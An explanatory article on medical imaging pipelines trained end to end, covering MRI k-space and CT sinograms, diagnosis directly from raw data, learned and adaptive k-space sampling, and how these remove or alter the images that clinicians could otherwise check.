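# Losing human-readable intermediate steps when AI pipelines are trained end to end: medical imaging and agent systems

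## What is a human-readable intermediate step?

A human-readable intermediate step is a result that an AI system produces between its input and its final output, and that a trained person can understand without help from the model that produced it. Examples include a scan image and a written plan. In medical imaging, the readable step is the image. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography (CT) scanners collect measurements, and a computer calculates an image from them. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also built systems that go from the measurements to a diagnosis without producing an image.

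### One heart scan, from signal to report

A doctor suspects that a woman's heart pumps too weakly and sends her for an MRI scan. A strong magnet lines up the hydrogen nuclei in her body, and a short radio pulse tips them out of line. As they settle back, they give off a weak signal that a coil near her chest picks up as a voltage. Other coils make the magnetic field vary slightly from place to place, so the signal's frequency and phase depend on where it came from. The scanner stores the result as a grid of numbers, which is not yet an image a person can look at.

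A computer then turns the grid into images of the beating heart, and a radiologist can see whether the patient moved, whether an implant has spoiled part of the picture, and what the heart looks like. Next, a program or the radiologist outlines the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood into the body, at its fullest and at its emptiest. A person can also check the outline against the image beneath it. If the chamber holds 150 millilitres when full and 90 when it has contracted, it pushes out 60 of 150, or 40 percent. That figure, the ejection fraction, goes into the report. Without the image and the outline, nobody reading the report can tell whether the figure is right.

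### Why raw data mean nothing to the eye

The grid of numbers from an MRI scanner is k-space. Each number in it measures one spatial frequency, which is easiest to picture as a pattern of stripes with a certain width and direction. The Fourier transform is the calculation that rewrites a picture as a sum of such patterns. As Wang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Computing for Medical Image Acquisition and Reconstruction*, explain, the physics of the scanner performs this transform by itself. If m(r) is the signal from the tissue at position r, the scanner records

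M(k) = ∫ m(r) e^(−2πi k·r) dr,

where k labels the stripe pattern. The integral runs over all the tissue being scanned, so every recorded value mixes contributions from everywhere. The inverse Fourier transform adds the patterns up again and returns the image.

For example, if a picture has two pixels with brightness 7 and 3, its Fourier transform also consists of two numbers, the sum 10 and the difference 4. Half the sum of these two numbers is 7, and half their difference is 3, which recovers the picture. Both 10 and 4 depend on both pixels. In a real scan, each of the tens of thousands of values in k-space likewise depends on the whole image, so a tumour appears as a slight change spread over the whole grid.

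CT raw data are unreadable for a different reason. An X-ray source circles the patient, and at roughly a thousand angles a row of detectors measures how much the beam has weakened on its way through the body. Each measurement is a sum along a line. Arranged by angle, the measurements form a sinogram, in which a single point in the body appears as a sine-shaped curve. Wang, Rajagopal and colleagues note that sinograms look little like anatomy and that doctors cannot interpret them directly.

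Reconstruction is the step that computes an image from either kind of raw data. With complete MRI data, it is little more than the inverse Fourier transform. Because scans are slow, hospitals usually shorten them by undersampling, which means collecting only part of the raw measurements. At eightfold acceleration, a scanner collects about one eighth of k-space, such as 32 of 256 columns. According to *Robustness of breast lesion segmentation under MRI undersampling* (2026), established methods routinely reach fourfold to eightfold acceleration.

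Undersampling makes reconstruction a harder problem, because many different pictures now fit the data. If the two-pixel scanner records only the 10, the picture could be 7 and 3, but also 5 and 5. Filling the gap with a zero gives 5 and 5, a uniform grey. In a real image the gaps typically produce overlapping ghost copies of the anatomy. Çukur, Dar and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction*, write the usual remedy as a search for the image m that minimises

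‖d − Am‖² + λΨ(m).

Here d is the collected data and A is the scanner's measuring process, so the first term penalises images that disagree with the data. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises implausible images. Experts used to write the plausibility rule Ψ by hand, but in newer methods a neural network learns it from example scans. With either method, part of the image from a fast scan comes from expectations about what bodies look like.

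### Pipelines, checkpoints and training

The woman's scan passed through a pipeline, a chain of processing steps in which each step uses the output of the one before. *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (Schönlieb and Shumaylov, 2025) describes the path from scanner to diagnosis and treatment planning as steps that hospitals usually carry out one after another. An intermediate step is anything a pipeline produces between its input and its final output, whether or not a person can read it.

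A checkpoint is a human-readable intermediate step that someone keeps so that people or independent software can check it. (Engineers also use the word for saved copies of a model's parameters, which is a different meaning.) If a program calculates an image, uses it and then deletes it, the image is readable but isn't a checkpoint, because it wasn't kept. The definition also applies to agent pipelines, in which language models plan, call tools and hand work to each other. In these pipelines, a stored written plan can be a checkpoint.

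Inside a neural network, information is held as a latent representation, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning for people. Zhang, Kafali and colleagues (2026), in *No Image, No Problem*, built a heart-scan system that relies on one. They first trained one network on heart images and another on undersampled raw scan data (k-space). They then adjusted both until they gave similar lists of numbers for the same patient and dissimilar lists for different patients. After that, they used only the k-space network, and small add-on networks used its output to estimate heart volumes, detect diseases or draw outlines. Nobody assigned a meaning to any entry in the list, so a cardiologist could not interpret it, although an add-on network can estimate the mass of the left ventricle from the list as a whole. Direct inference means predicting a diagnosis or measurement from raw data without first producing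 an image for people, as this system does.

The way an engineer trains a pipeline determines what its intermediate outputs look like. Suppose one network reconstructs chest images and a second searches them for lung nodules, small lumps that may be cancer. The engineer can train the two separately and grade the first on how closely its images match good reference images. In end-to-end training, the engineer instead adjusts both networks together to improve only the final output. When the detector misses a nodule, the training procedure traces the error back through both networks and changes the reconstruction as well. *End-to-end Lung Nodule Detection in Computed Tomography* (2017) is an early example. It connects a reconstruction network that imitates five iterations of a conventional algorithm to a detection network, then tunes the whole chain in a final stage of training "to maximize the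 detection performance only".

Joint training is a compromise between the two. The engineer trains all steps together, but on a weighted sum:

total error = w × (error in the image) + (1 − w) × (error in the diagnosis).

If w is zero, this becomes end-to-end training, and a good image no longer earns the pipeline anything except where it helps the diagnosis.

### Two scores

Most of the experiments on such pipelines report one of two measures. One is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well a classifier ranks sick cases above healthy ones. For example, if a program gives two sick patients scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy people scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one sick and one healthy person. The sick person has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring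 gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Zhang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.737 for coronary artery disease, using k-space data that they simulated from heart images. This means that the system scores a person with the disease above a person without it in about 74 of 100 pairs. That figure can make the system sound more useful in a clinic than it would be. About 7 percent of the people in the study had the disease. At the threshold used for the published results, the system detected half of those cases, and only one in five of the people it flagged were actually sick.

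The Dice score measures the overlap between a predicted outline and the true one, from 0 to 1. It is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If the true outline covers 100 pixels, the prediction covers 80, and they share 72, the score is 144/180 = 0.8. Zhang and colleagues reach an average of 0.85 for parts of the heart at 8-fold acceleration. A prediction can score high despite a serious mistake. If a tumour consists of a main mass of 90 pixels and a separate deposit of 10, a program that outlines the mass perfectly but misses the deposit still scores 0.95.

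### Why drop the image?

Time and money are the most practical reasons for skipping the image. Yen, Singhal and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling of k-space in Magnetic Resonance for Rapid Pathology Prediction*, report that an MRI scan can take up to 40 minutes, depending on the body part, because a sharp picture needs so many measurements. A yes-or-no answer may need far fewer, especially with learned acquisition, in which a trained model chooses what the scanner collects. In the two-pixel case, we can't recover the picture from the number 10, but we can tell whether the total brightness exceeds 8. We can't tell which pixel is brighter, so the saving depends on the question. González-Cebrián, García-Cristóbal and colleagues (2025), in *An imageless magnetic resonance framework for fast and cost-effective decision-making*, also attribute the price of the machines to the need for an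 image people can read, since only a faithful picture requires such uniform magnets and such precise coils. They propose much simpler scanners that are not designed to produce an image. In their test, a three-second scan was enough to detect multiple sclerosis lesions with an AUROC close to 0.95, but the brains, lesions and scanner were all simulated.

The other reasons are that the image can leave out information and that its viewer is now often a program. *Breaking boundaries in radiology*, a study of CT raw data, examined radiomic features, which are numerical descriptions of shape and texture that software extracts from scans. For about 14 percent of them, the correlation used to gauge the effect of reconstruction fell below 0.8, so reconstruction does disturb some of what a diagnostic program works with. In MRI, however, the Fourier transform itself loses nothing, as González-Cebrián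 and colleagues point out, just as 7 and 3 can be recovered from their sum, 10, and their difference, 4. Any loss has to come from elsewhere, for example from the way an algorithm fills gaps or smooths noise to make the image look better to a viewer. *Deep MRI Reconstruction* (2019) observes that in radiomics the images are not meant for visual inspection at all, which leaves little reason to optimise them for it. Even so, *Robustness of breast lesion segmentation under MRI undersampling* notes that most automated outlining of lesions still starts from a reconstructed image.

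### "Rawdiomics"

Wang, Kalra and colleagues (2021) named the direct analysis of raw data "rawdiomics" in *Systems and methods for integrating tomographic image reconstruction and radiomics*, a patent they filed in June 2018 and received three years later. They wanted to improve lung cancer screening, where CT scans produce many false alarms and radiologists struggle to tell harmless nodules from malignant ones. They hoped that software with access to everything in the raw data would do better. The patent covers two designs. One joins a reconstruction network to an analysis network and still produces an image as an intermediate step. The other maps raw data straight to findings, and only this design is called rawdiomics. However, the inventors' worked example classifies nodules from ordinary images rather than raw data.

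*Preliminary landscape analysis of deep tomographic imaging patents* (Yang, Lizotte and colleagues, 2023) lists a Philips application for diagnosis from raw data with a priority date of 31 May 2017, about two weeks before the first Rensselaer filing. The review, which two of the Rensselaer inventors co-wrote, also extends "rawdiomics" to the design that keeps an image, so readers can't tell from the word alone whether a system has one.

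In December 2018, *Machine Friendly Machine Learning* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2018) compared a network trained to find bleeding in the brain from sinograms with a standard network that used CT images. The sinogram network scored an AUROC of 0.918, against 0.898 for the image network. When the researchers limited both kinds of data to the brightness range that radiologists use for the brain, the image network did better, scoring 0.972 against 0.951. The researchers had no access to real raw data, so they calculated the sinograms from finished images. Those sinograms could not contain any information lost in reconstruction, so the experiment shows that a machine can read a sinogram but not whether real raw data hold more information than the image.

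### Removed, changed or unread

A readable step can drop out of use in three ways, and they leave a would-be checker in quite different positions.

The pipeline may remove the human-readable step. In the system of Zhang and colleagues, only latent numbers lie between k-space and the diagnosis. But it is not always clear whether the step is gone. The classifier that Yen and colleagues use takes k-space as input, applies a layer of learned filters and then an inverse Fourier transform, and passes the result on. That result is laid out like an image, but nobody designed it for viewing, and the training doesn't reward a likeness to anatomy.

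End-to-end training may also keep the intermediate step but change its meaning. *A Review on Deep Learning in Medical Image Reconstruction* (2019) describes a CT system in which reconstruction and lung nodule recognition were trained together. The reconstruction favoured image quality inside the lungs and neglected it elsewhere, because the rest of the chest did not matter for the task. The output is still a chest image, but a radiologist who used it to examine the spine would be relying on a region where training did not reward accuracy.

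The step can also stay the same while people stop reading it. In radiomics, a conventional algorithm produces a conventional image, but only software opens the file. A hospital could reverse this by asking a radiologist to look at the images, provided it has kept them.

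## How can a scanner learn to collect only what a diagnosis needs?

A hospital that has deleted its images can recompute them if it has kept the complete raw data. With learned acquisition this is no longer possible, because the scanner collects only the measurements that a trained model selects for diagnosis rather than for reconstructing an image. The method depends on a classifier that still works when most of the raw data (k-space) is missing.

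### A classifier that tolerates gaps

Singhal, Sudarshan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Feasibility of Machine Learning Augmented Magnetic Resonance*, built such a classifier and called it KSPACE-NET. Its input is the k-space grid, with zeros wherever the scanner collected nothing. The first layer applies small learned filters that respond to features such as edges. Normally a network slides a filter across an image, an operation called convolution. A theorem about the Fourier transform F makes it possible to start from k-space instead:

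F(image ∗ filter) = F(image) × F(filter).

The star stands for convolution, and the multiplication on the right is entry by entry. The scanner already measures F(image), which is k-space, so the network multiplies it by the Fourier transform of the filter and applies the inverse Fourier transform to get a filtered image.

The two-pixel picture with brightness 7 and 3 has the k-space values 10 and 4. A filter that subtracts its neighbour from each pixel has the Fourier transform 0 and 2. Multiplying the two transforms gives 0 and 8, and the inverse transform of these is 4 and −4, which matches 7 − 3 and 3 − 7. Because the filter multiplies the 10 by 0, it would give the same result if the scanner had never collected that value.

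The filtered images then go to an ordinary image-recognition network, which outputs the probability of disease. Like MRI signals, these images are made of complex numbers, each with a magnitude (size) and a phase. Singhal and colleagues give the network both parts, whereas Yen and colleagues give it only the magnitude. In the example, keeping only the magnitude turns both 4 and −4 into 4, so the network can detect an edge but not which side is brighter.

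The filtered images inside KSPACE-NET are not suitable for a radiologist to read. When the scanner collects only 8 percent of k-space, the missing columns distort the images, and the filters and the magnitude step remove more information.

To make the classifier handle missing measurements, Singhal and colleagues drew a new random sampling pattern for every batch of training scans. At most sampling rates, this worked better than training on one fixed pattern, even when they tested on that same fixed pattern.

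### One pattern for every patient

Singhal and colleagues used this classifier to search for a good pattern. Their method, EMRT (End-to-end Magnetic Resonance Triaging), generates many random patterns and scores each by the average log-probability that the classifier assigns to the correct labels for a set of scans. It then uses the best-scoring pattern for all patients.

The score has a basis in information theory. The mutual information between the disease label y and the collected data x measures how much the data reveal about the label:

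I(y; x) = E[log p(y | x)] − E[log p(y)].

E denotes an average over patients. The second term depends only on how common the disease is, so it is the same for every pattern, and the patterns can be ranked by the first term alone. Suppose the classifier gives the correct labels of three patients probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 with pattern A, and 0.99, 0.95 and 0.3 with pattern B. The averages of the logarithms are −0.23 and −0.42. Pattern A ranks higher because the logarithm falls steeply at low probabilities, so the third patient's 0.3 greatly lowers B's average.

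EMRT used 5 percent of k-space for knees and 8 percent for brains and prostates. For sprains of the anterior cruciate ligament (ACL) in the knee, it detected 80 percent of the affected slices and correctly cleared 81 percent of the others. An image classifier given complete data scored 81 and 82 percent. For brain masses, EMRT detected more than the classifier (89 percent versus 82) but correctly cleared fewer (70 percent versus 80).

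Singhal and colleagues also tried the conventional order, in which they chose a pattern for image quality, reconstructed images from the same small share of k-space and then classified those images. That pipeline detected only 74 percent of the ACL sprains and 74 percent of the brain masses. Its pattern clustered around the centre of k-space, where the low frequencies describe broad shapes. The EMRT patterns also included columns far from the centre, which carry fine detail.

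### Choosing column by column

EMRT's sampling pattern is fixed before any patient arrives, whereas ASMR (Adaptive Sampling for Magnetic Resonance), which Yen and colleagues built a year later, chooses each column of k-space based on the columns already collected. They trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. The state is the k-space grid, with the collected columns filled in and zeros elsewhere. Each action selects one more column. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that a KSPACE-NET classifier assigns to the correct label once it has the new column. Yen and colleagues trained the classifier beforehand and froze it, so only the policy, the network that chooses columns, changes during this training.

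A knee scan in their data has 400 columns, and a budget of 8 percent allows 32 of them. Suppose the ligament is torn, and after nine columns the classifier puts the probability of a tear at 0.6. The policy assigns a probability to each of the 391 remaining columns and draws one. Adding that column raises the classifier's estimate to 0.8. The reward is the log of the probability assigned to the correct label, with a maximum of zero, so it rises from log 0.6 = −0.51 to log 0.8 = −0.22. If the ligament had been intact, the same change would have lowered the probability of the correct label, "no tear", from 0.4 to 0.2 and the reward from −0.92 to −1.61.

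ASMR adds up the rewards of all the steps, with a slight discount for later ones, so a useful column adds more to the total if it comes early. Ignoring the discount, three steps at a probability of 0.8 add up to −0.67. Two steps at 0.6 followed by one at 0.8 add up to −1.24, although the classifier ends equally certain. Several other systems instead reward the improvement at each step, which for the step from 0.6 to 0.8 is log 0.8 − log 0.6 = 0.29. The policy needs the correct label only during training. For a new patient, it picks 32 columns from the data alone, and the frozen classifier then predicts the label.

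Yen and colleagues tested ASMR on knee and brain scans from fastMRI, a public collection of raw MRI data, and on 313 prostate scans. On six of eight tasks, ASMR with 8 percent of k-space performed within 2 percent of an image classifier that used complete data. The table gives AUROC at that sampling rate for ASMR and for EMRT, which Yen and colleagues reran on their own data.

| Task | Test slices with the condition | EMRT | ASMR |
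|---|---|---|---|
| Knee: ACL sprain | 3.6% | 0.885 | 0.938 |
| Knee: meniscal tear | 11.9% | 0.913 | 0.947 |
| Knee: other abnormality | 16.8% | 0.811 | 0.877 |
| Brain: oedema | 2.4% | 0.821 | 0.868 |
| Brain: enlarged ventricles | 2.3% | 0.894 | 0.906 |
| Brain: mass | 2.4% | 0.824 | 0.877 |
| Brain: abnormal | 23.9% | 0.750 | 0.749 |
| Prostate: significant cancer | 6% | 0.835 | 0.787 |

The prostate result is awkward because prostate screening was the use that Singhal and colleagues had in mind. At a threshold where ASMR detects 90 percent of the slices with cancer, it clears only about half of the slices without cancer. With cancer in 6 percent of slices, roughly one in ten flagged slices shows it. Yen and colleagues warn that a sudden expansion of screening can produce false positives that harm patients, and call for extensive clinical trials first.

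Yen and colleagues compared several ways of choosing columns while keeping the classifier the same. On average, ASMR beat columns drawn at random, with a preference for the centre, by 1.3 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) on the knee, 2 on the brain and 2.3 on the prostate, with a wider gap at the lowest sampling rates. Random columns did nearly as well, so most of ASMR's performance comes from a classifier that can work with missing columns. ASMR's lead over a policy trained for image quality was larger, at 2.9 points on the knee and 7 on the brain. By these averages, columns chosen for image quality did worse on the brain than random ones, perhaps partly because the classifier had trained on random patterns.

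### Does the pattern have to depend on the patient?

In the same year, Du, Dharmakumar and Tsaftaris tested patient-level sampling on tears of the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee, in *The MRI Scanner as a Diagnostic* (2024). Their system starts with 16 random columns out of 320 and adds up to 64 more, using features from the classifier's inner layers to choose each one. At 7 percent of k-space, or about 22 columns, it reached an AUROC of 0.780 and had largely levelled off. It first chose a mix of low frequencies and some high ones, then concentrated on particular high frequencies. Forcing it to begin with a block of central columns covering 5 percent of k-space lowered the AUROC from 0.794 to 0.743.

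Neither experiment compared the adaptive policy with a fixed sequence trained in the same way. Yen and colleagues did include a fixed sequence, but they built it by repeatedly adding whichever column improved the score most. Puglisi, Jaubert and colleagues (2026) ran the stricter comparison in *Disentangling Policy Design in Task-Driven MRI Acquisition*. They took the original ASMR code and trained a second version whose only input was the number of columns left to collect, so it could learn only one sequence for all patients. It matched or beat the original on all three knee tasks. In their own set-up, which also covered brain scans, information about the patient gave no consistent advantage either. The reported benefit of adapting to the patient probably came from comparing the adaptive policy with a weak baseline.

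A fixed sequence of measurements is easier to check than one that changes from patient to patient, because engineers can study it in advance. For example, they can apply it to stored complete scans and look at the resulting images. If the sequence changes with each patient, they can examine typical sequences but not the one the next patient will get.

A scan can still adapt its length. Puglisi and colleagues let the classifier end the scan once its confidence passed a threshold, with a maximum of 32 readouts (a readout is one line of measurements). At a threshold of 95 percent, slices with a meniscal tear took 30 readouts on average and slices without one took 10. Much of this difference came from slices outside the part of the knee where tears usually occur. Tear-free slices from within that part took 26 readouts on average.

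### Two questions in one scan

A doctor who finds a ligament injury also needs to know how bad it is. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Sampling for MRI-based Sequential Decision Making*, trained one policy to serve both questions in a single scan. Its reward at each step is

(1 − w) × (improvement in detection) + w × (improvement in grading),

where w grows as the scan proceeds. Early columns therefore serve mainly to detect the injury and later ones to grade it. The second term counts only for injured knees.

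For ACL sprains, performance on the combined task levelled off after 13 more columns beyond the initial 16, while a policy trained for image quality needed 72 more. For a common type of scan that collects four columns every two seconds, the researchers calculate that this would take 16 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for the image-quality policy. At that rate, a complete scan of 320 columns would take 160 seconds.

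With 9 percent of k-space, the new system's AUROC for detection was 0.893, compared with 0.902 for the image classifier with complete data, but it missed more high-grade injuries. Of the 65 high-grade cases in the test set, the classifier missed 7. The new system missed an average of 12.7 over three training runs, and 13.7 when it collected 25 percent of k-space. Du and colleagues call a gap of this size modest and weigh it against the faster scan. For an injury that is not an emergency, saving two and a half minutes does not seem worth missing five or six more serious cases in 65. A lower threshold might catch some of them but would raise more false alarms.

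Claims that a system "matches" a complete scan also need care, because the result depends on which classifier reads the complete scan. In grading ACL injuries, the reference classifier of Du and colleagues scored only 0.710 with complete data, while their policy scored 0.881 with 9 percent. Part of a scan cannot hold more information than the whole, so the reference classifier must have used the complete data poorly. It had only 1,120 injured slices to learn from. *Frequency-Hierarchical Active k-Space Sampling for Diagnostic MRI* (Xu, Anvari Hamedani and colleagues, 2026) used the same data split, and its reference classifier reached 0.837. The system in that paper, HieraSample, gives firmer support to the idea that a partial scan can be enough for a diagnosis. In detecting ACL injuries, it equalled a strong reference of 0.939 at 6-fold to 10-fold acceleration, though with a single training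 run.

### From stored scans to a working scanner

These experiments were all retrospective. The researchers took complete archived scans, hid most of k-space and revealed it bit by bit. A real scanner cannot jump freely between parts of k-space. In November 2026, Puglisi and colleagues still left for future work both the limits on how fast the scanner's magnetic fields can change and the stray electrical currents that these changes induce.

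HieraSample selects individual points of k-space, which puts it further from practical use in one respect. Scanners collect whole lines, so skipping scattered points does not shorten the scan of a slice in proportion to the number of points skipped. A version that chose whole lines did almost as well on ACL injuries.

The experiments also simplify the data to the signal of a single receiver coil, although modern scanners use several, each more sensitive to the tissue near it. For many of the scans, that single signal is a mathematical combination of several coils' signals. The studies also score slices rather than patients. At 8 percent sampling, ASMR correctly clears 83 percent of knee slices that show no ACL sprain. A knee scan in the test set has about 36 slices, so if errors in different slices were independent, only about one healthy knee in 750 would have no false alarms. The errors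 are not independent, and a sensible rule for combining slices would help, but these results are not enough to calculate a patient-level error rate.

Choosing columns during the scan requires the scanner to send data to the policy and apply its choice within milliseconds. Du and colleagues (2026) note that most current scanners do not offer such a feedback loop as standard. They cite two earlier projects as evidence that it is feasible on a clinical machine. One of them used physiological signals to steer the sampling of heart scans. A fixed sequence would not need the loop, since a technician could load it in advance.

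### Measurements that nobody made

A system that diagnoses from complete raw data doesn't produce an image, but if a doctor doubts the diagnosis, someone can still make one by running an ordinary reconstruction on the stored data. With learned acquisition, the scanner never collects most of those data because the diagnosis doesn't need them.

As with any undersampled scan, many different pictures fit the data that remain. If m is the image and A the measuring process, the scanner delivers Am. Now let n be any pattern made up only of frequencies that the scanner skipped. Then An = 0, and

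A(m + n) = Am + An = Am.

The two pictures m and m + n produce identical data, so no future algorithm can use that data to tell them apart. A knee scan that measures 32 of 400 columns leaves the other 368 undetermined. Using several coils would narrow the possible pictures, but at such low sampling much of any reconstruction would still be guesswork.

In one example from Singhal and colleagues, a lesion is plainly visible in the image from complete data but not in the images that a leading reconstruction method produced from 12.5 percent and 8 percent of k-space.

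Data chosen for a diagnosis can sometimes still produce an image. Du and colleagues (2026) reconstructed images from the columns their policy chose when it collected 25 percent of k-space. On a standard index of similarity to the complete image, where 1 means identical, the results scored 0.653 for the ACL task. Columns chosen for image quality also scored 0.653, and random columns scored 0.668. Joint structures and tissue boundaries survived in the examples. However, no radiologist assessed the images, and a similarity index can stay high while a small lesion disappears. A usable picture may remain at 25 percent, but the striking savings come from collecting only 5 to 10 percent.

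The choice of measurements matters as well as their number. HieraSample always begins with a disc of low frequencies that covers 5 percent of k-space. On a square grid, this disc is about a quarter as wide as the grid, so it would yield a blurred image with roughly a quarter of the normal resolution in each direction. *Anatomical Token Uncertainty for Transformer-Guided Active MRI Acquisition* (2026) describes a sampler that reconstructs an image at every step and uses it to decide what to collect next. By contrast, one of the two simulated protocols of González-Cebrián and colleagues uses no gradient, the varying magnetic field that tells the scanner where a signal comes from. The scanner records only the summed signal of the whole slice. A network can estimate from this signal how much diseased tissue the slice contains, but the data contain no information about where the tissue is.

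Singhal and colleagues imagine a clinic where a cheap device in a primary care practice produces only a risk score. Doctors send patients with a high score for a full MRI exam or a biopsy, and patients with a low score return to periodic screening. If the device misses a cancer, the patient gets a low score and doctors have no image from that day to re-examine, and a later scan would not show the body as it was then.

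The classifier's mistakes also affect what the scanner collects, because its scores are the reward. Du and colleagues tested this in 2026 by deliberately damaging the classifier. Flipping a tenth of the severity labels in its training data lowered the resulting system's AUROC by 7 percent, and leaving out the correction for the rarity of injuries lowered performance by 35 percent. A hospital that discovers such a fault can train a better classifier and run it on its whole archive if the scans are complete, but with learned acquisition the archive contains only the columns that the faulty classifier rewarded.

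## Is diagnosis from raw data more accurate than diagnosis from images?

With learned acquisition, a hospital gives up the image in return for a shorter scan. Direct inference from a complete scan does not shorten the scan, so the usual argument for it is accuracy. Reconstruction might discard information that matters for the diagnosis. An ideal classifier would do at least as well with raw data as with an image, because it could compute the image itself. But real networks are trained on a few hundred or a few thousand scans, and one form of the data may be much harder to learn from than the other.

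### Four networks for breast tumours

In May 2026, *Robustness of breast lesion segmentation under MRI undersampling* compared four networks that outline breast tumours, using real k-space data from a public collection. The scores come from 63 examinations of women with confirmed cancer.

The standard image network applies an inverse Fourier transform to the k-space data and keeps only the magnitude of each pixel. A variant also keeps the phase. The pure k-space network predicts the k-space version of the tumour outline without forming an image, and a final inverse Fourier transform converts this prediction into the outline. The hybrid has two learned stages with a fixed inverse Fourier transform between them. The first modifies the k-space data, and the second draws the outline from the resulting image-like maps.

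| Network | Dice, complete data | 4-fold acceleration | 16-fold acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, magnitude only | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Image, with phase | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Pure k-space | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Hybrid | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

With complete data, the hybrid and the standard image network did about equally well, and the pure k-space network did far worse. All four networks rely on small filters that combine neighbouring values. Neighbouring pixels in an image often belong to the same tumour, but every value in k-space depends on the whole breast. In the hybrid, a fixed Fourier step restores the signal's spatial positions before the second stage has to locate anything.

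The hybrid's lead at 16-fold acceleration must come from how it processes the data. The inverse Fourier transform is reversible, so the image network with phase had exactly the same information and still scored only 0.04. The hybrid's first stage can work on the gaps in k-space before the transform turns them into ghost copies of the breast. The hybrid is slower, taking 132 milliseconds compared with 13 for the image networks.

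A Dice score of 0.23 is still very low. If the true and the predicted tumour each cover 100 pixels, they share only 23. The standard image network missed the tumour completely in 73 percent of patients. Dedicated systems that use complete images from several types of scan often reach 0.7 to 0.85, so neither result at 16-fold acceleration would be useful in a clinic. The test was difficult for all the networks because they had trained with at most 4-fold undersampling. It also favoured the hybrid in one respect, because the image networks worked on pictures made with zeros in place of the missing data, whereas a hospital would run a proper reconstruction first.

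### A stronger opponent

Much of the same group made a better comparison five months later. *End-to-end prostate lesion segmentation and detection from undersampled diffusion-weighted MRI* (Rotkopf, Schlimbach and colleagues, 2026) used 269 prostate MRI examinations that measured how freely water moves through tissue. Radiologists had rated a lesion as highly suspicious in 64 of them.

Their system, VarNet-Seg, does reconstruct an image. It alternates six times between a small network that improves the image and a data-consistency step that moves the result towards the scanner's measurements. In the two-pixel example, suppose the scanner recorded only the sum, 10, and the network proposes pixels of 8 and 4, which have a sum of 12 and a difference of 4. Full data consistency replaces the sum with the measured 10 and keeps the difference of 4, which gives pixels of 7 and 3. VarNet-Seg learns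 how much of this correction to apply. A second network then outlines the lesions. The researchers used joint training, so the error included both mistakes in the outline and the reconstructed image's difference from the complete image.

With complete data, VarNet-Seg reached a Dice score of 0.40 and a network with a fixed conventional reconstruction reached 0.39, a difference that was not significant. At 8-fold acceleration, VarNet-Seg scored 0.22, while a network with a fixed reconstruction that left the missing values at zero scored 0.14. When the researchers trained VarNet-Seg's reconstruction separately and froze it before training the second network, the score was 0.17. Part of the gain therefore came from a better reconstruction and part from joint training.

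Better outlines did not help identify the patients with a lesion. Rotkopf and colleagues scored each patient by the total volume of the predicted lesions. At 8-fold acceleration, this gave an AUROC of 0.633 for VarNet-Seg and 0.635 for an image network with a fixed reconstruction. With complete data, the figures were 0.750 and 0.765. At 12-fold acceleration, VarNet-Seg performed close to chance. One reason the better outlines did not help may be that the average Dice score covers only the patients with a lesion, so false alarms in the other 205 do not lower it.

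### Prostates and knees

In *Efficient Complex-Valued Vision Transformers for MRI Classification Directly from k-Space*, Rempe, Rotkopf and colleagues (2026) tried to fit the network to k-space instead of adding a Fourier step. Their system, kViT, is a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of its input to each other. It divides k-space into 16 rings around the centre, each with the same number of values. The inner rings encode broad shapes and the outer rings encode fine detail.

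On complete prostate scans, kViT, which works from raw data, reached an AUROC of 0.782, compared with 0.801 for the best image network. At 16-fold acceleration, kViT scored 0.770 and the image network 0.703. On knee scans, kViT scored lower than the image network with complete data (0.845 versus 0.890) but higher at 10-fold acceleration (0.822 versus 0.801). Above 10-fold, all the networks declined sharply.

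Rempe and colleagues suspect that the type of disease explains the difference. Prostate cancer changes the texture of a region, which shifts energy from some frequencies to others, and the rings can capture this shift. A torn ligament or meniscus is a break at a particular place and angle, and the rings discard information about direction.

On the prostate task, kViT scored 0.773 at 24-fold acceleration, which removes 23 of every 24 values. This was almost the same as its score with complete data, so the network probably made little use of the removed values even when it had them. Maps of its attention also show that it concentrates on the centre of k-space. The test set contained only 41 patients, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain.

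Removing the phase from kViT's input lowered its AUROC from 0.782 to 0.685 with complete data, and from 0.770 to 0.551 at 16-fold acceleration. The researchers see this as evidence that diagnosis should use the phase, which ordinary images leave out. But phase in k-space also carries position. For example, k-space would represent a two-pixel image by the sum and difference of its values. The images "7 and 3" and "3 and 7" both have the sum 10, and their differences are 4 and −4, so they can't be told apart without the sign, which is the phase in this case. In the breast study, giving an image network the phase lowered its score.

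The same institute had earlier developed a network for prostate scans. *Tumor likelihood estimation on MRI prostate data by utilizing k-Space information*, a summary by Rempe, Hörst and colleagues for the 2025 meeting of the International Society for Magnetic Resonance in Medicine, reports an AUROC of 0.861 with complete k-space and 0.780 at 16-fold acceleration. It gives no figure for an image network to compare these with. The result shows that k-space contains usable signs of cancer, which was expected because the image is computed from k-space.

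### Heart measurements

The largest experiment, Zhang and colleagues' k-MTR, used simulated heart scans of 42,000 people. In the first of its three training stages, one network learns to fill in hidden patches of heart images, and another learns to fill in missing k-space. The second stage matches the two networks' latent representations, with the image network receiving complete images and the k-space network receiving only undersampled data. This pushes the k-space network to infer what the missing data would have shown. The third stage trains the k-space network alone on each medical task.

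Without the second stage, the average error in the ejection fraction rose from 3.1 to 6.1 percentage points. So although k-MTR needs no image of a new patient, its accuracy depends heavily on complete images of earlier patients.

The table gives average errors for two measurements. The undersampled data are at 4-fold acceleration.

| Measurement | Image network, complete images | Image network, undersampled images | k-MTR, undersampled k-space |
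|---|---|---|---|
| Ejection fraction (percentage points) | 2.95 | 3.30 | 3.14 |
| Volume of the full left ventricle (ml) | 6.58 | 7.35 | 8.15 |

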